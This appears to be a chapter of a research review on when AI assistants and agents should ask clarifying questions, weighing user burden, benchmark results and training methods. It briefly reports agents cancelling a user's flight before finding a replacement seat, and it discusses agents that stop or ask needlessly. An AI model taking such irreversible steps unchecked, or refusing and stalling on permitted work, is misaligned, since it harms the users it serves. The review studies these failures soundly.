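Satisfaction ratings and clicks don't translate easily into a measure of burden that an assistant could weigh against the benefit of an answer. Google researchers tried a more concrete measure for a system that identifies skin conditions. It requests three photographs and asks 25 questions, spread over six screens, about matters such as age, symptoms and medical history. In *MINT*, Freyberg, Guha Roy and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the number of these requests. Their program asks whichever remaining question it estimates would change the predicted diagnoses most, and stops when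 no question would change them enough.

One study estimated the burden of each question from records of how many real users reached each screen. If 1% of users left at a screen, each question on it had a burden of 1%. The study then simulated the process on 2,099 stored cases. Whenever the program asked for something, the simulated user left with the probability recorded for that screen. Several questions on the same screen counted only once.

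If every question and photograph were required, 4.6% of users would leave before seeing a result, compared with 3.1% if MINT chose what to ask. The range printed beside the 4.6% figure is 3.9% to 4.4%, so at least one of those three numbers is wrong.

Freyberg and colleagues report that more users would therefore see a correct result, meaning one with the true condition among the top three suggestions. Their main figures don't support this. The system was 63.1% accurate with all the information, so about 60% of users would see a correct result after drop-out. The paper gives full figures for two MINT versions, which typically asked eight and four questions respectively. These were 61.2% and 59.5% accurate, so about 59% and 58% of users would see a correct result after drop-out. The claim can hold only if the simulated version was more accurate than both.

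Drop-out is a useful measure because it is actual user behavior and converts easily into the units of the value calculation. If a completed Lisbon booking is worth 10 and 1% of users give up when a question appears, drop-out alone makes the question cost 0.1. 10% of users would have to give up for drop-out to justify a cost of 1.

Drop-out rates don't measure the annoyance of users who stay. Someone worried about a changing mole will put up with a lot before closing the app, so a low drop-out rate may reflect how much users need the result. The method also assumes that the decision to leave depends only on the current screen. If a user quits at the sixth screen because of the previous five, the method attributes the drop-out entirely to the questions on the sixth. The simulation explicitly relied on this assumption and on the assumption that question order has no effect, but survey research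 gives reason to doubt both.

### Interruption budgets

In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues measured the burden on users by scoring the questions that models asked. They tested eight language models as customer-service agents for shops, an airline and a telephone company, with another model playing the customer. An *interruption budget* limited how many questions an agent could ask. Identity checks and confirmations that company policy required did not count towards it.

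Each question has an attention cost of

1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is the question's readability, from 0 to 20, and v is how useful the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. A language model assigns both scores. v is high only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it and the customer can supply it. A question about a shopper's preferred size can get a high v, while a request to confirm the only order on the account gets a low one. A clear, necessary question with r = 18 and v = 9 has a cost of 1.2, compared with 2.3 for a muddled, avoidable one with r = 10 and v = 2. The cost of a conversation is the sum of the costs of its questions.

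Two professional annotators read 120 pairs of transcripts to test whether this cost matched human impressions. Both transcripts in a pair came from the same model doing the same task. In 60 pairs the number of questions differed, and in the other 60 it was equal but the attention costs differed by at least 0.5. The annotators judged which conversation was more tiring overall and which had the more burdensome questions. The table shows how often each measure agreed with them, excluding ties. Guessing would agree about half the time.

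| Measure | More burdensome questions | More tiring overall |
|---|---|---|
| **Pairs with different counts** | | |
| Number of questions | 90.8% | 62.5% |
| **Pairs with equal counts** | | |
| Full attention cost | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Usefulness alone | 71.1% | 73.6% |
| Readability alone | 62.7% | 57.3% |
| Number of words in the questions | 49.6% | 56.7% |

Annotators nearly always found the questioning more burdensome when there were more questions, but the number of questions was a weak guide to how tiring they found the whole conversation. One reason is that a count treats necessary and pointless questions alike, and the pointless ones seem to tire people. The count also probably omits much of what the customer has to deal with. In the telephone company's tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 countable questions per conversation when it had no limit, but it also sent about 12 messages that the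 rules exempted from the count.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The annotators were reading other people's conversations, so they reported how tiring an exchange looked rather than their own fatigue. Their instructions for judging the questions mentioned frequency, readability and justification, which are the components of the attention cost. The instructions for judging overall tiredness mentioned none of these, so the overall tiredness column is better evidence. The equal-count pairs also differed much more in usefulness than in readability, which left little chance of detecting an effect of readability. With 60 pairs of each type, the true rate of agreement on overall tiredness could plausibly be 53 to 73% for the count and 65 to 85% for the attention cost.

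Budgets of one, two and three questions reduced the attention cost by 73%, 52% and 36%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of the score they achieved with unlimited questions. However, the agents could achieve much of that score without asking anything. Of the extra score that questions brought, the three budgets preserved 49%, 71% and 80%. Questions beyond a budget of three added about 1.8 points out of 100 for each unit of attention cost. The three-question limit therefore benefits only customers who would give up more than that to avoid a unit of attention cost.

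The right limit on questions also varied by task. In online shopping, a limit of one question kept 93% of the benefit of asking, because an agent could ask about size, colour and price in one message. In the other three settings, the same limit kept 20 to 35%. Simply telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16%.

Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each question against a record of what the customer had already said before asking it. This cut the cost by a further 13% with little loss of score, mostly by removing questions that were not worth asking. In the shopping tasks, however, the check sometimes blocked necessary questions because the agent mistook the options on a product page for the customer's own preferences. All these tests used simulated customers, so the results don't show whether real customers would get bored and leave.

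### Less checking

Zheng and colleagues studied what users do after they have answered questions. In their experiment, half of the 180 participants answered two questions before each recommendation. Each participant worked through three tasks, such as buying a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Every task had three parts, each combining a firm requirement with an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose to install it themselves or pay someone to do it.

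The assistant's questions covered two of the three preferences in each task. The researchers had prepared the paragraphs of its replies in advance, so that it followed any preference it had asked about and chose at random otherwise. Two of the three replies each participant saw broke one of the requirements. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might read a plan that respected this choice but needed a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on screen, so a participant could find the error by checking the reply against them.

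| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted unchanged: all replies | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged: correct replies | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged: faulty replies | 39% | 52% |
| Named the planted error in a faulty reply | 38% | 30% |
| Average satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one for naming the error. Participants who had answered questions also reviewed correct replies more quickly, so the time difference isn't only due to dealing with errors.

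Higher acceptance was partly a benefit. Because the assistant had asked, its correct replies were more often what these participants wanted, and they requested changes on grounds of taste for only 11% of replies, against 19% in the other group. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct replies and 13 for faulty ones, so the questions seem to have made people more accepting in general without making them worse at telling good replies from bad. When the researchers later revealed the error to each participant, 40% of those who had answered questions said they had noticed it, compared with 50% of the others, but this difference was also not significant. An experiment of this size could easily miss a modest effect, so it leaves open whether questions make people overlook errors they would otherwise have caught.

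The evidence is stronger for the parts of the task that the questions covered. Among participants who answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty reply unchanged when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They named the error in 23% of cases when it was in a part they had been asked about and in 37% when it was elsewhere. Both differences were significant, and both come from comparing the same people's responses to different replies.

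Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel settled. A participant who has said "I'll fit it myself" and then reads a plan for doing so may see no reason to check the delivery date. But the parts the assistant asked about were also the only ones tailored to the participant's answers, and people may look less closely at a recommendation that suits them. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The difference matters little for an assistant that always uses the answers it gets, but if tailoring is what makes people less careful, an assistant that could infer the user's preferences would not avoid the problem by not asking.

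Participants rated the questions at about 8 out of 10 for usefulness, and most did not think that answering them took much extra effort. They felt less need to double-check the replies than the other group did, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher. They also spent about 26 seconds less reviewing each reply and 21 seconds less on the page where they accepted it or requested changes. The questions therefore made the whole task quicker, unless answering the two of them took longer than the time saved.

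The effect outside the laboratory depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how much harm its errors do. Two thirds of the replies in this experiment were faulty, far more than anyone would tolerate from a real assistant, and no participant had to use the lock they chose. People with something at stake might check more carefully. The experiment also tested only errors that broke a requirement. In a pilot with 21 people, six found an error of that type, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the assistant's sources. If people rarely catch factual errors anyway, questions can't make them miss many more.

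### A price that changes

The value-of-information rule compares what a question is worth with a cost, c, which Dong and colleagues kept the same for every question. A more realistic version would have to include both effort and checking:

c = E(q, h) + f × d × L

E is the effort and annoyance that question q causes the user after the conversation so far, h. The rest is the expected loss from the user checking the result less carefully after answering. Here f is the probability that the result contains an error the user could catch, d is how much less likely the user is to catch it after answering, and L is the loss if the user misses it.

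To see how much the last part can vary, suppose d is 0.13, the rise in acceptance of faulty replies in the experiment. This rough figure may be too high, since some participants probably accepted those replies because the replies suited them better. For a Lisbon booking where a missed error loses 6, the last part is 0.52 if two bookings in three are faulty, as in the experiment, and 0.04 if one in twenty is. If the booking is non-refundable and a missed error loses 60, it is 0.39 even at one in twenty. The burden of the same question on the same user therefore depends on what the assistant is about to do.

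The proof that information is never harmful assumes that whoever receives an answer can ignore it. It doesn't fully apply here because, even if the assistant ignores the user's answer, being asked will have made the user less watchful. Asking about one thing can also make the user less likely to correct another. For example, a user who has just chosen a quiet district over a central one may not notice that the quiet hotel costs €230 a night when the limit was €200.

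The effort term varies too. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues modeled it as growing with message length, but in the transcript comparisons, the length of the questions hardly predicted which conversation annotators found more tiring, while their usefulness predicted it fairly well. (The pairs were of similar length overall, so this was not a full test of length.) Useless questions already have a low value in the formula, but assigning them more effort as well is not double counting, because the annotators also found them more tiring.

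Users also lose patience over a conversation, and a poor question may leave them less willing to answer a better one later. A program that weighs each question separately, with a fixed penalty, will tend to use up the user's patience on whichever questions come up first. Training that deducts the same amount for every question tends to produce the same behavior.

Nobody has measured E and d together for the same users, so an assistant can only estimate this loss. It can do more to reduce the errors themselves. Zheng and colleagues recommend that an assistant check its work most thoroughly in the parts it has asked about, since users are least likely to find mistakes there. In the Lisbon case, after the user chooses a quiet district, the assistant would compare the hotel's price, dates and cancellation terms with the original request before booking.

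## Do language models ask too little, too much or too late?

Most tests find that language models ask too little. They nearly always respond to factual questions and requests for research reports without asking for clarification, and often without mentioning that the request could be read in more than one way. Agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, vary more. Some hardly ever ask, while others ask more than twice as many questions as another agent for the same benefit. Agents also sometimes raise a problem only after taking a step they can't undo.

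Judging whether models ask too little or too much requires a standard, and the OpenAI and Anthropic guidance described earlier doesn't set a rate for asking questions. It leaves the assistant to judge whether an ambiguity is genuine and whether a question is worth the inconvenience. By that standard, an assistant that rarely asks may be behaving well, so long as its wrong guesses do little harm or the user can see them.

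### Answering without asking

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the models more accurate but even less likely to ask.

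Several models also called more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, so their success at recognizing ambiguous questions came partly from applying the label too freely. Those judgments would be a poor guide to when to ask a clarifying question, even if the models acted on them. The models were also old, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, with some Claude 3.5 and Qwen2.5 models.

Failing to ask also does little harm with questions like these, because a user who meant the 1982 film can see the mistake at once if the answer says "in the 2014 film". Su and Cardie sorted responses into answers, questions and refusals, so their figures don't show how many answers named the version.

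That difference matters more in a long report. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, measured it for deep-research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations. They began with three junior researchers who reworded their requests after an agent's first report disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final request included information that the first one lacked. This was usually a limit on scope (such as a period or a population), a precise technical term, or a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from requests in three existing benchmarks and sorted the agents' responses into three groups. The table shows the results when all three kinds were missing, with the range across the benchmarks.

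| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption and continued | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

With only one kind of information missing, GPT-5.4 asked in fewer than 10% of cases and the other two in fewer than 5%.

When all three kinds of information were missing from the request, the reports scored between 26% and 65% lower against the original, complete request. The citations stayed about as accurate as before, so checking the references would not have alerted a user to the problem. In one example, the complete request was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who had just had their tonsils out. Without the mention of tonsils, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people coughing up blood, and its score halved.

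However, some of these agents had little reason to notice any ambiguity. A request for the benefits and risks of inhaled tranexamic acid is a complete question, and nothing in it reveals that the user had tonsil surgery in mind. DR Tulu also doesn't accept follow-up messages, so if it had asked a question, the user would have had no report and no way to reply. And the sorting relied on what the agents wrote. If they are like the models Su and Cardie tested, some were able to recognize the ambiguity but didn't mention it.

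Stating an assumption didn't obviously help. In three of four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports with no sign that the agent had noticed a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents state assumptions mainly when a request is especially unclear, which would produce this pattern even if the statements did no harm. Their scores also couldn't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the user can object to it.

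Models also ask too little in longer conversations. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested ten models on 6,120 multi-turn conversations with simulated users, who behaved in six ways and did not always answer clearly. The models consistently asked for less clarification than they needed.

### What agents gain by asking

A test of whether agents ask enough needs tasks where the missing detail really matters. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, made such tasks by deleting details from complete ones and watching what agents did without them. The deleted details were of four kinds:

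- *Goal* information says what the agent should produce.
- *Constraints* are rules and limits, such as a budget or a date range.
- *Inputs* are the files or data to use.
- *Context* is background knowledge, such as which team "the team" means.

Pu and colleagues discarded any deletion that left a different but sensible task. For example, a request for a list of users aged 18 to 34 would become a request for every user if it lost the age range, and no agent could guess that anything was missing. Of the 285 incomplete tasks they kept, some were impossible without the missing detail, and in others the agent could usually work it out.

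The agents then tried the tasks with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the deleted details. The tasks came from MCP-Atlas (software tool use), SWE-Bench Pro (code repair) and TheAgentCompany (simulated office work). In this table, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tool use: ask rate | Tool use: solved without and with questions | Code repair: ask rate | Code repair: solved without and with questions |
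|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42%, 74% | 81% | 69%, 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47%, 78% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39%, 71% | 11% | 79%, 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46%, 72% | 12% | 69%, 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44%, 65% | 0% | 73%, 72% |

Pu and colleagues describe the ask rate as the share of attempts that included a question, but their other counts imply lower rates for tool use than the ones they report, such as 56% instead of 73% for Sonnet 4.5. The reported rates may be the share of tasks on which at least one of the three attempts included a question.

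GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more tool-use tasks out of 100 when they could ask questions. But GPT-5.2 asked about 480 questions over its 300 attempts, while Sonnet 4.5 asked 186. GPT-5.2 therefore asked about 15 questions for each additional task solved, and Sonnet 4.5 asked about 6. If answering questions is any burden to the user, GPT-5.2 probably asked too many.

The same habit helped GPT-5.2 on code repair, where it solved 91% of the incomplete tasks and 88% of the complete originals. Sonnet 4.5 solved 96% of the originals but only 79% of the incomplete versions, and it recovered none of the difference because it seldom asked. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have asked too little about code while asking fairly efficiently about tool use.

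Smaller gains in these tests are hard to interpret. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on code repair, yet its score for partly completed tasks rose by seven points when it had the question tool. The rise of four to seven points in the share of office tasks solved is therefore weak evidence that questions helped.

#### One more question

Pu and colleagues compare models by gain per question, the improvement in score divided by the number of questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ratio on the office tasks, six times that of GPT-5.2, but its score rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 6.5 for GPT-5.2. An agent can do well on this measure by stopping after its most useful question. The value-of-information rule instead depends on what the next question would add.

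Pu and colleagues came closer to measuring that in an experiment with Sonnet 4.5 on the tool-use tasks. They added a note about the user to the agent's instructions. One version described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, and another described a supervisor sitting beside the agent, waiting to answer questions.

| Note about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in partial-credit score |
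|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 points |

Going from 124 questions to 186 added about 0.11 points per extra question, and going from 186 to 266 added about 0.03. Whether those last 80 questions were too many depends on how much the user's time is worth, which the experiment didn't specify. The experiment does show that Sonnet 4.5 can adjust how much it asks, since it asked least when the user was busy and the missing detail was harmless, and most when the user was waiting and the detail was essential.

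A language model also judged the quality of the questions. Among attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something, the judge found needless questions in 38% and a failure to ask enough in 21%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 8% and 31%. GPT-5.2 therefore asked a lot but didn't always ask what it needed to know. The most common fault was putting several questions into one message, although in the shopping tests described earlier, doing so let an agent settle size, colour and price with a single interruption.

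The deletions may have made the gaps unusually easy to notice. When Pu and colleagues instead replaced a detail with vague words such as "the file", which real users write all the time, agents often made confident and incorrect assumptions.

#### Newer models

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 263 pairs of tasks. An agent could carry out the first task in each pair as written. The second was identical except for one change that gave the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail or two records that contradicted each other. The agent passed a pair only if it acted on the first task and either refused or asked a question on the second, so an agent that always acted or always stopped would score zero.

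The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, passed 59.5% and 59.4% of the pairs. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks that they should have carried out and stopped correctly in 59% of the others. Only Opus 4.7 did better at stopping (79%) than at acting (77%).

Two of the eight task types are especially relevant to clarifying questions. This table includes only pairs in which the model handled the clear version correctly, and shows how often it stopped on the other version.

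| Model | A detail is missing | The requested action is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 35% |

All three models did better when a detail was missing than when the request had several readings. This makes sense, because a booking form with no date is visibly incomplete, while an agent can still act on an ambiguous instruction. Each type had only 30 to 39 pairs, so the figures are rough. The older GPT-5.4 stopped on 67% of the ambiguous actions, which suggests newer models don't reliably do better. Across generations, Claude and Gemini models got better at stopping, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at stopping.

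The models were also barely more cautious when the stakes were higher. An agent should be more careful about deleting a file than about writing a summary, but the models refused or asked a question in 63% of tasks that would change something and 62% of tasks that required only a report.

### Asking at the wrong time

An agent can ask a sensible question too late for the answer to help. Liu and colleagues describe a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some leading models cancelled the flight, found that no suitable seat was available, and only then told the user, who was left with neither flight.

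In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues measured what delay costs in less dramatic cases. They used 84 of the LHAW tasks and prevented the agents from asking, so that the results would not depend on whether an agent noticed the gap. They proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the agent the complete request three times and averaged the number of actions it took.
2. They gave it the incomplete request and inserted the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. The detail arrived as an ordinary message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format."
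3. They compared the agent's success with its success on the complete request and on the incomplete request with no later message.

They expected the detail to lose value as the agent committed itself to a course of action, and expressed this as a bound:

VoI_d(t) ≤ VoI_d(0) · (1 − C_d(t))

Here d is the kind of information, t is when it arrives, and C_d(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. Suppose a detail would have raised the chance of success by 40 percentage points if given at the start. If three quarters of the agent's actions so far have depended on it, it can now add at most 10 points.

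Information about the goal should lose value quickly because it affects nearly every step. In one task, the user wanted spreadsheet data in CSV format, but the request didn't specify the format. By the halfway point, two of three models had built their work around another format and had to discard three to five actions. By the 90% point, all three had finished in the wrong format. Information about inputs should keep its value longer, because an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can search the database, and what it learns while searching remains useful.

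The bound is better as a statement of the idea than as a measurement. It assumes that the agent can't undo its work, although an agent can often rewrite a file. It also gives strange results early on. If the agent's first action depended on the goal, C is 1 and the bound implies that the information has lost all its value, even though the agent has wasted only one step.

This table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, depending on when the detail arrived.

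| Missing information | Start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool use | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, tool use | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, code repair | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, code repair | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

The tool-use tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% of the way through a task was after the first or second action. A message about the goal at that point restored nearly all of the lost performance, but by 30% of the way through, most of the benefit was gone.

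Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through a task, but their figures hardly support the contrast with information about goals. On the tool-use tasks, both kinds of information lost about three quarters of their benefit between the 10% and 30% points. The remaining benefit for inputs was three percentage points, equivalent to about one of the 28 combinations of task and model. In code repair, information about the goal held its value at least as well as information about inputs.

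The paper's summary also claims that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. That was true of clarifications about inputs in the tool-use tasks, but in code repair, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 46% to 71%. An early answer is clearly better, but how quickly an answer loses value with delay seems to depend at least as much on the type of task as on the kind of information, perhaps because an agent can revise code until it submits it.

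#### When models choose the moment

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide for themselves when to ask, in 100 sessions each on seven incomplete office tasks.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | never asked |

The instructions told the models that critical information might be missing and that they should ask for it. Without being told this, they would probably have asked even less.

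Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but it asked nothing in 48% of its sessions, even though every task was missing some information. Some of the gaps were harmless, so asking in 52% of sessions could be too much, too little or about right. The three models' success rates on these tasks don't show which. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions and Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, but the two differ in many ways besides the questions they ask.

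The evidence that these questions came too late is also indirect. The case for asking about goals almost at once comes from the tool-use tasks, but the sessions used office tasks. When the researchers inserted information about the goal into office tasks, the agents solved 8% to 12% of them, whatever the timing, and they solved 12% with no message. These sessions don't show that asking halfway through did any damage, though it is probably late for many jobs.

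Agents cannot always ask early. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), from Scale AI, gives agents tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that they can discover only by starting the work. An agent may have to open two files to see that they contradict each other. It should then ask before taking any step that depends on the answer. An agent rebooking a flight, for example, would look for a new seat first. If it found none, it would ask the user and wait for a reply before cancelling the original booking.

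### Claude Code in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers everyday use rather than tests in which researchers decide what information is missing. It reports on about 500,000 sessions in which people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, for their own work. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

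Anthropic takes Claude's more frequent questions on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but complex tasks also involve more decisions. If a complex task involves five times as many decisions as a simple one, an agent that asks twice as often is asking about a smaller share of them.

Claude itself sorted the reasons for stopping, and these were the most common:

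| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

The most common reason users interrupted Claude Code, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Claude could perhaps have asked for some of that context, but the category also includes corrections of plain mistakes, which no question would have prevented.

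Anthropic warns against reading too much into these figures. Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect how often it asks. The company also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026 and don't measure whether a question was worth the interruption.

In the LHAW results, Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked about incomplete code-repair tasks, although it had a tool for asking. In Claude Code, by contrast, a person is usually at the keyboard, and half of all the agent's turns last less than about 45 seconds. Questions take little time in that setting, but so do corrections, and experienced users rely on them, interrupting in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

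### Do people ask more?

People don't ask about every ambiguity either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examines 100 conversations in which one person told another how to build a structure from coloured blocks in a game like Minecraft. Only the person giving instructions could see the target. In 16 places, a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to two or more things in front of the builder. Each time, the builder guessed and placed a block instead of asking which one the other person meant.

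The same builders asked many other questions. Most conversations included at least one clarifying question, usually about something the instruction had omitted, such as the colour of the blocks or which way they should face. Builders also often placed some blocks and then asked "like that?"

Guessing suited this task because mistakes could be corrected quickly and reliably. Moving a misplaced block took a moment, and the other person could object straight away. Guessing still went wrong sometimes, as when one builder misunderstood "now the same thing on the other side" and had to redo a lot of work.

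Madge and colleagues gave language models the same conversations up to the same points. Llama 3.3, the largest model they tested, asked about five of the 16 ambiguous phrases. The prompt required the models to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear, so this result doesn't show that models are more careful than people. None of the models acted first and then checked, as the builders tended to.

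That habit is the important difference between a builder's guess and a research agent's. The builder guesses about one block and shows the result at once, whereas a deep-research agent guesses at the start, runs a series of searches based on that guess, and delivers a finished report in which the guess may not be visible. Working this way is much riskier than what the builders did.

### Why the ask rate is a poor measure

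Suppose two assistants receive the same 100 requests, 50 of which need a clarifying question. One assistant asks about exactly those 50, and the other asks only about the 50 that were already clear. Both have an ask rate of 50%, although the first is always right and the second is always wrong. The second assistant asks both too much and too little, but its overall ask rate doesn't reveal either fault.

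How often a model asks also depends heavily on how researchers set up the test. On incomplete office tasks, Pu and colleagues report an ask rate of 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 23% in Gulati and colleagues' sessions. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 32% and 0%. The models were the same, but the two studies used different selections of tasks and may have counted differently.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* uses a score that penalizes both errors. Precision, P, is the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap. Recall, R, is the share of the gaps that its questions address. The score combines them:

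Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On a task with four gaps, an agent that asks nothing scores 0. An agent that asks 20 questions, four of which cover the gaps, has perfect recall but a precision of 0.2, so it scores 0.33. One that asks a single question covering one gap scores 0.4, and one that asks four questions and covers three gaps scores 0.75.

The failures that HiL-Bench found would be hard to tell apart using only the rate at which agents ask questions. Some agents were confident in a wrong belief and never detected a gap in what they knew. Others detected a lot of uncertainty but still made errors. Others asked broad, imprecise questions and didn't correct course. Asking more questions might help an agent that has noticed a gap, but an agent that hasn't noticed one wouldn't know what to ask.

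Ask-F1 gives every gap the same weight, so missing a question about a report's font counts as much as missing one about who should receive a payment. It also doesn't depend on when the agent asks, so an agent that cancelled a flight before asking the right question could still get full marks. A better score would weight each gap by the harm of a wrong guess and give no credit for a question that came too late to prevent that harm.

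LHAW and the studies built on it also start from complete requests and hide part of them, so the simulated user always has the answer. These tests can show whether an agent gets a detail the user already knows. However, Claude Code's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches, and a user who had not thought about the approach before would not have an answer ready.

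## Can models be trained to ask better questions?

Training can make models ask much better questions, at least when the user already has the answers. One small model learned to recover nearly three times as much missing information from the same number of questions, and another matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. But nearly all of this training uses simulated users who are given a definite intent. It therefore teaches models to retrieve existing answers, and the results provide little evidence about users who don't have any.

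### Why ordinary training discourages asking

After a language model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it on people's preferences. Annotators read a conversation and rank several candidates for the assistant's next message, and training makes the model more likely to write messages like the highly ranked ones. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages questions. A question's benefit comes later in the conversation, so annotators who judge one message at a time may prefer a complete answer, even one based on a guess.

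Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, also attribute the problem to training on single replies. They removed information from real requests to a commercial assistant and gave the results to seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None asked questions on more than 11% of these requests. An instruction that encouraged questions raised Qwen3.5-27B's rate from 2% to 47% on the vaguest requests. The researchers conclude that earlier training had suppressed an ability the model already had. However, with the same instruction, the model also asked questions on 43% of the complete requests, so it was asking almost regardless of whether anything was missing.

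Neither study compared how often a model asks before and after preference training, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Scoring a question by what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi scored each model response by simulating the conversation that would follow. They used factual questions for which annotators had found several acceptable answers, and treated each answer as what one simulated user wanted. Suppose three users ask "Who played Annie?" and each means a different film. A direct answer satisfies at most one of them. If the model asks which film they mean, it can answer each user separately, and all three may get what they wanted. A response's score is the share of users it eventually satisfies. Ties go to the direct answer, so it wins when all three users mean the same film and it would satisfy them.

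The researchers trained three small models to prefer higher-scoring questions, and these models scored 33 to 37 out of 100 for answer accuracy. The same models scored 28 to 31 when a conventional program, built from rankings of single replies, chose the preferred questions. This is the best evidence that judging one message at a time misses what makes a question useful, although it concerns which question to ask, not whether to ask one.

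The models learned much less about when to ask. The best scores came from versions that asked a clarifying question every time. A version of Llama 3 that could choose whether to ask did so 57% of the time and scored 29. Llama 2's choices matched human judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

Asking for clarification also raised Llama 3's score on unambiguous questions, from 31 to 43. Part of this gain may come from the simulated user, whose instructions included the correct answer. The researchers discarded replies that stated the answer outright, but the remaining replies could still contain hints. A real user asking who played Annie wouldn't know the actress's name, so they couldn't hint at it.

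### Recovering deleted details

Pranav M R and colleagues start from a complete description of what the user wants, so they know exactly what is missing from the request. They use detailed descriptions that people wrote of photographs, and train a model to ask questions before composing instructions for an image generator. The method works as follows:

1. A language model splits a description into separate details. It gives each one an importance between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the car red?"
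2. The program deletes between 1 and 15 details, choosing important ones more often, and a language model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
3. The assistant, an 8-billion-parameter model called Qwen3-8B, asks one question for each deleted detail. A simulated user with the full description answers only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes a new description from the request and the answers.
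5. Another model checks which of the deleted details the new description contains.

The reward is the share of the missing utility that the assistant recovered:

u = Σ_{i∈H} w_i · χ_i / Σ_{i∈H} w_i

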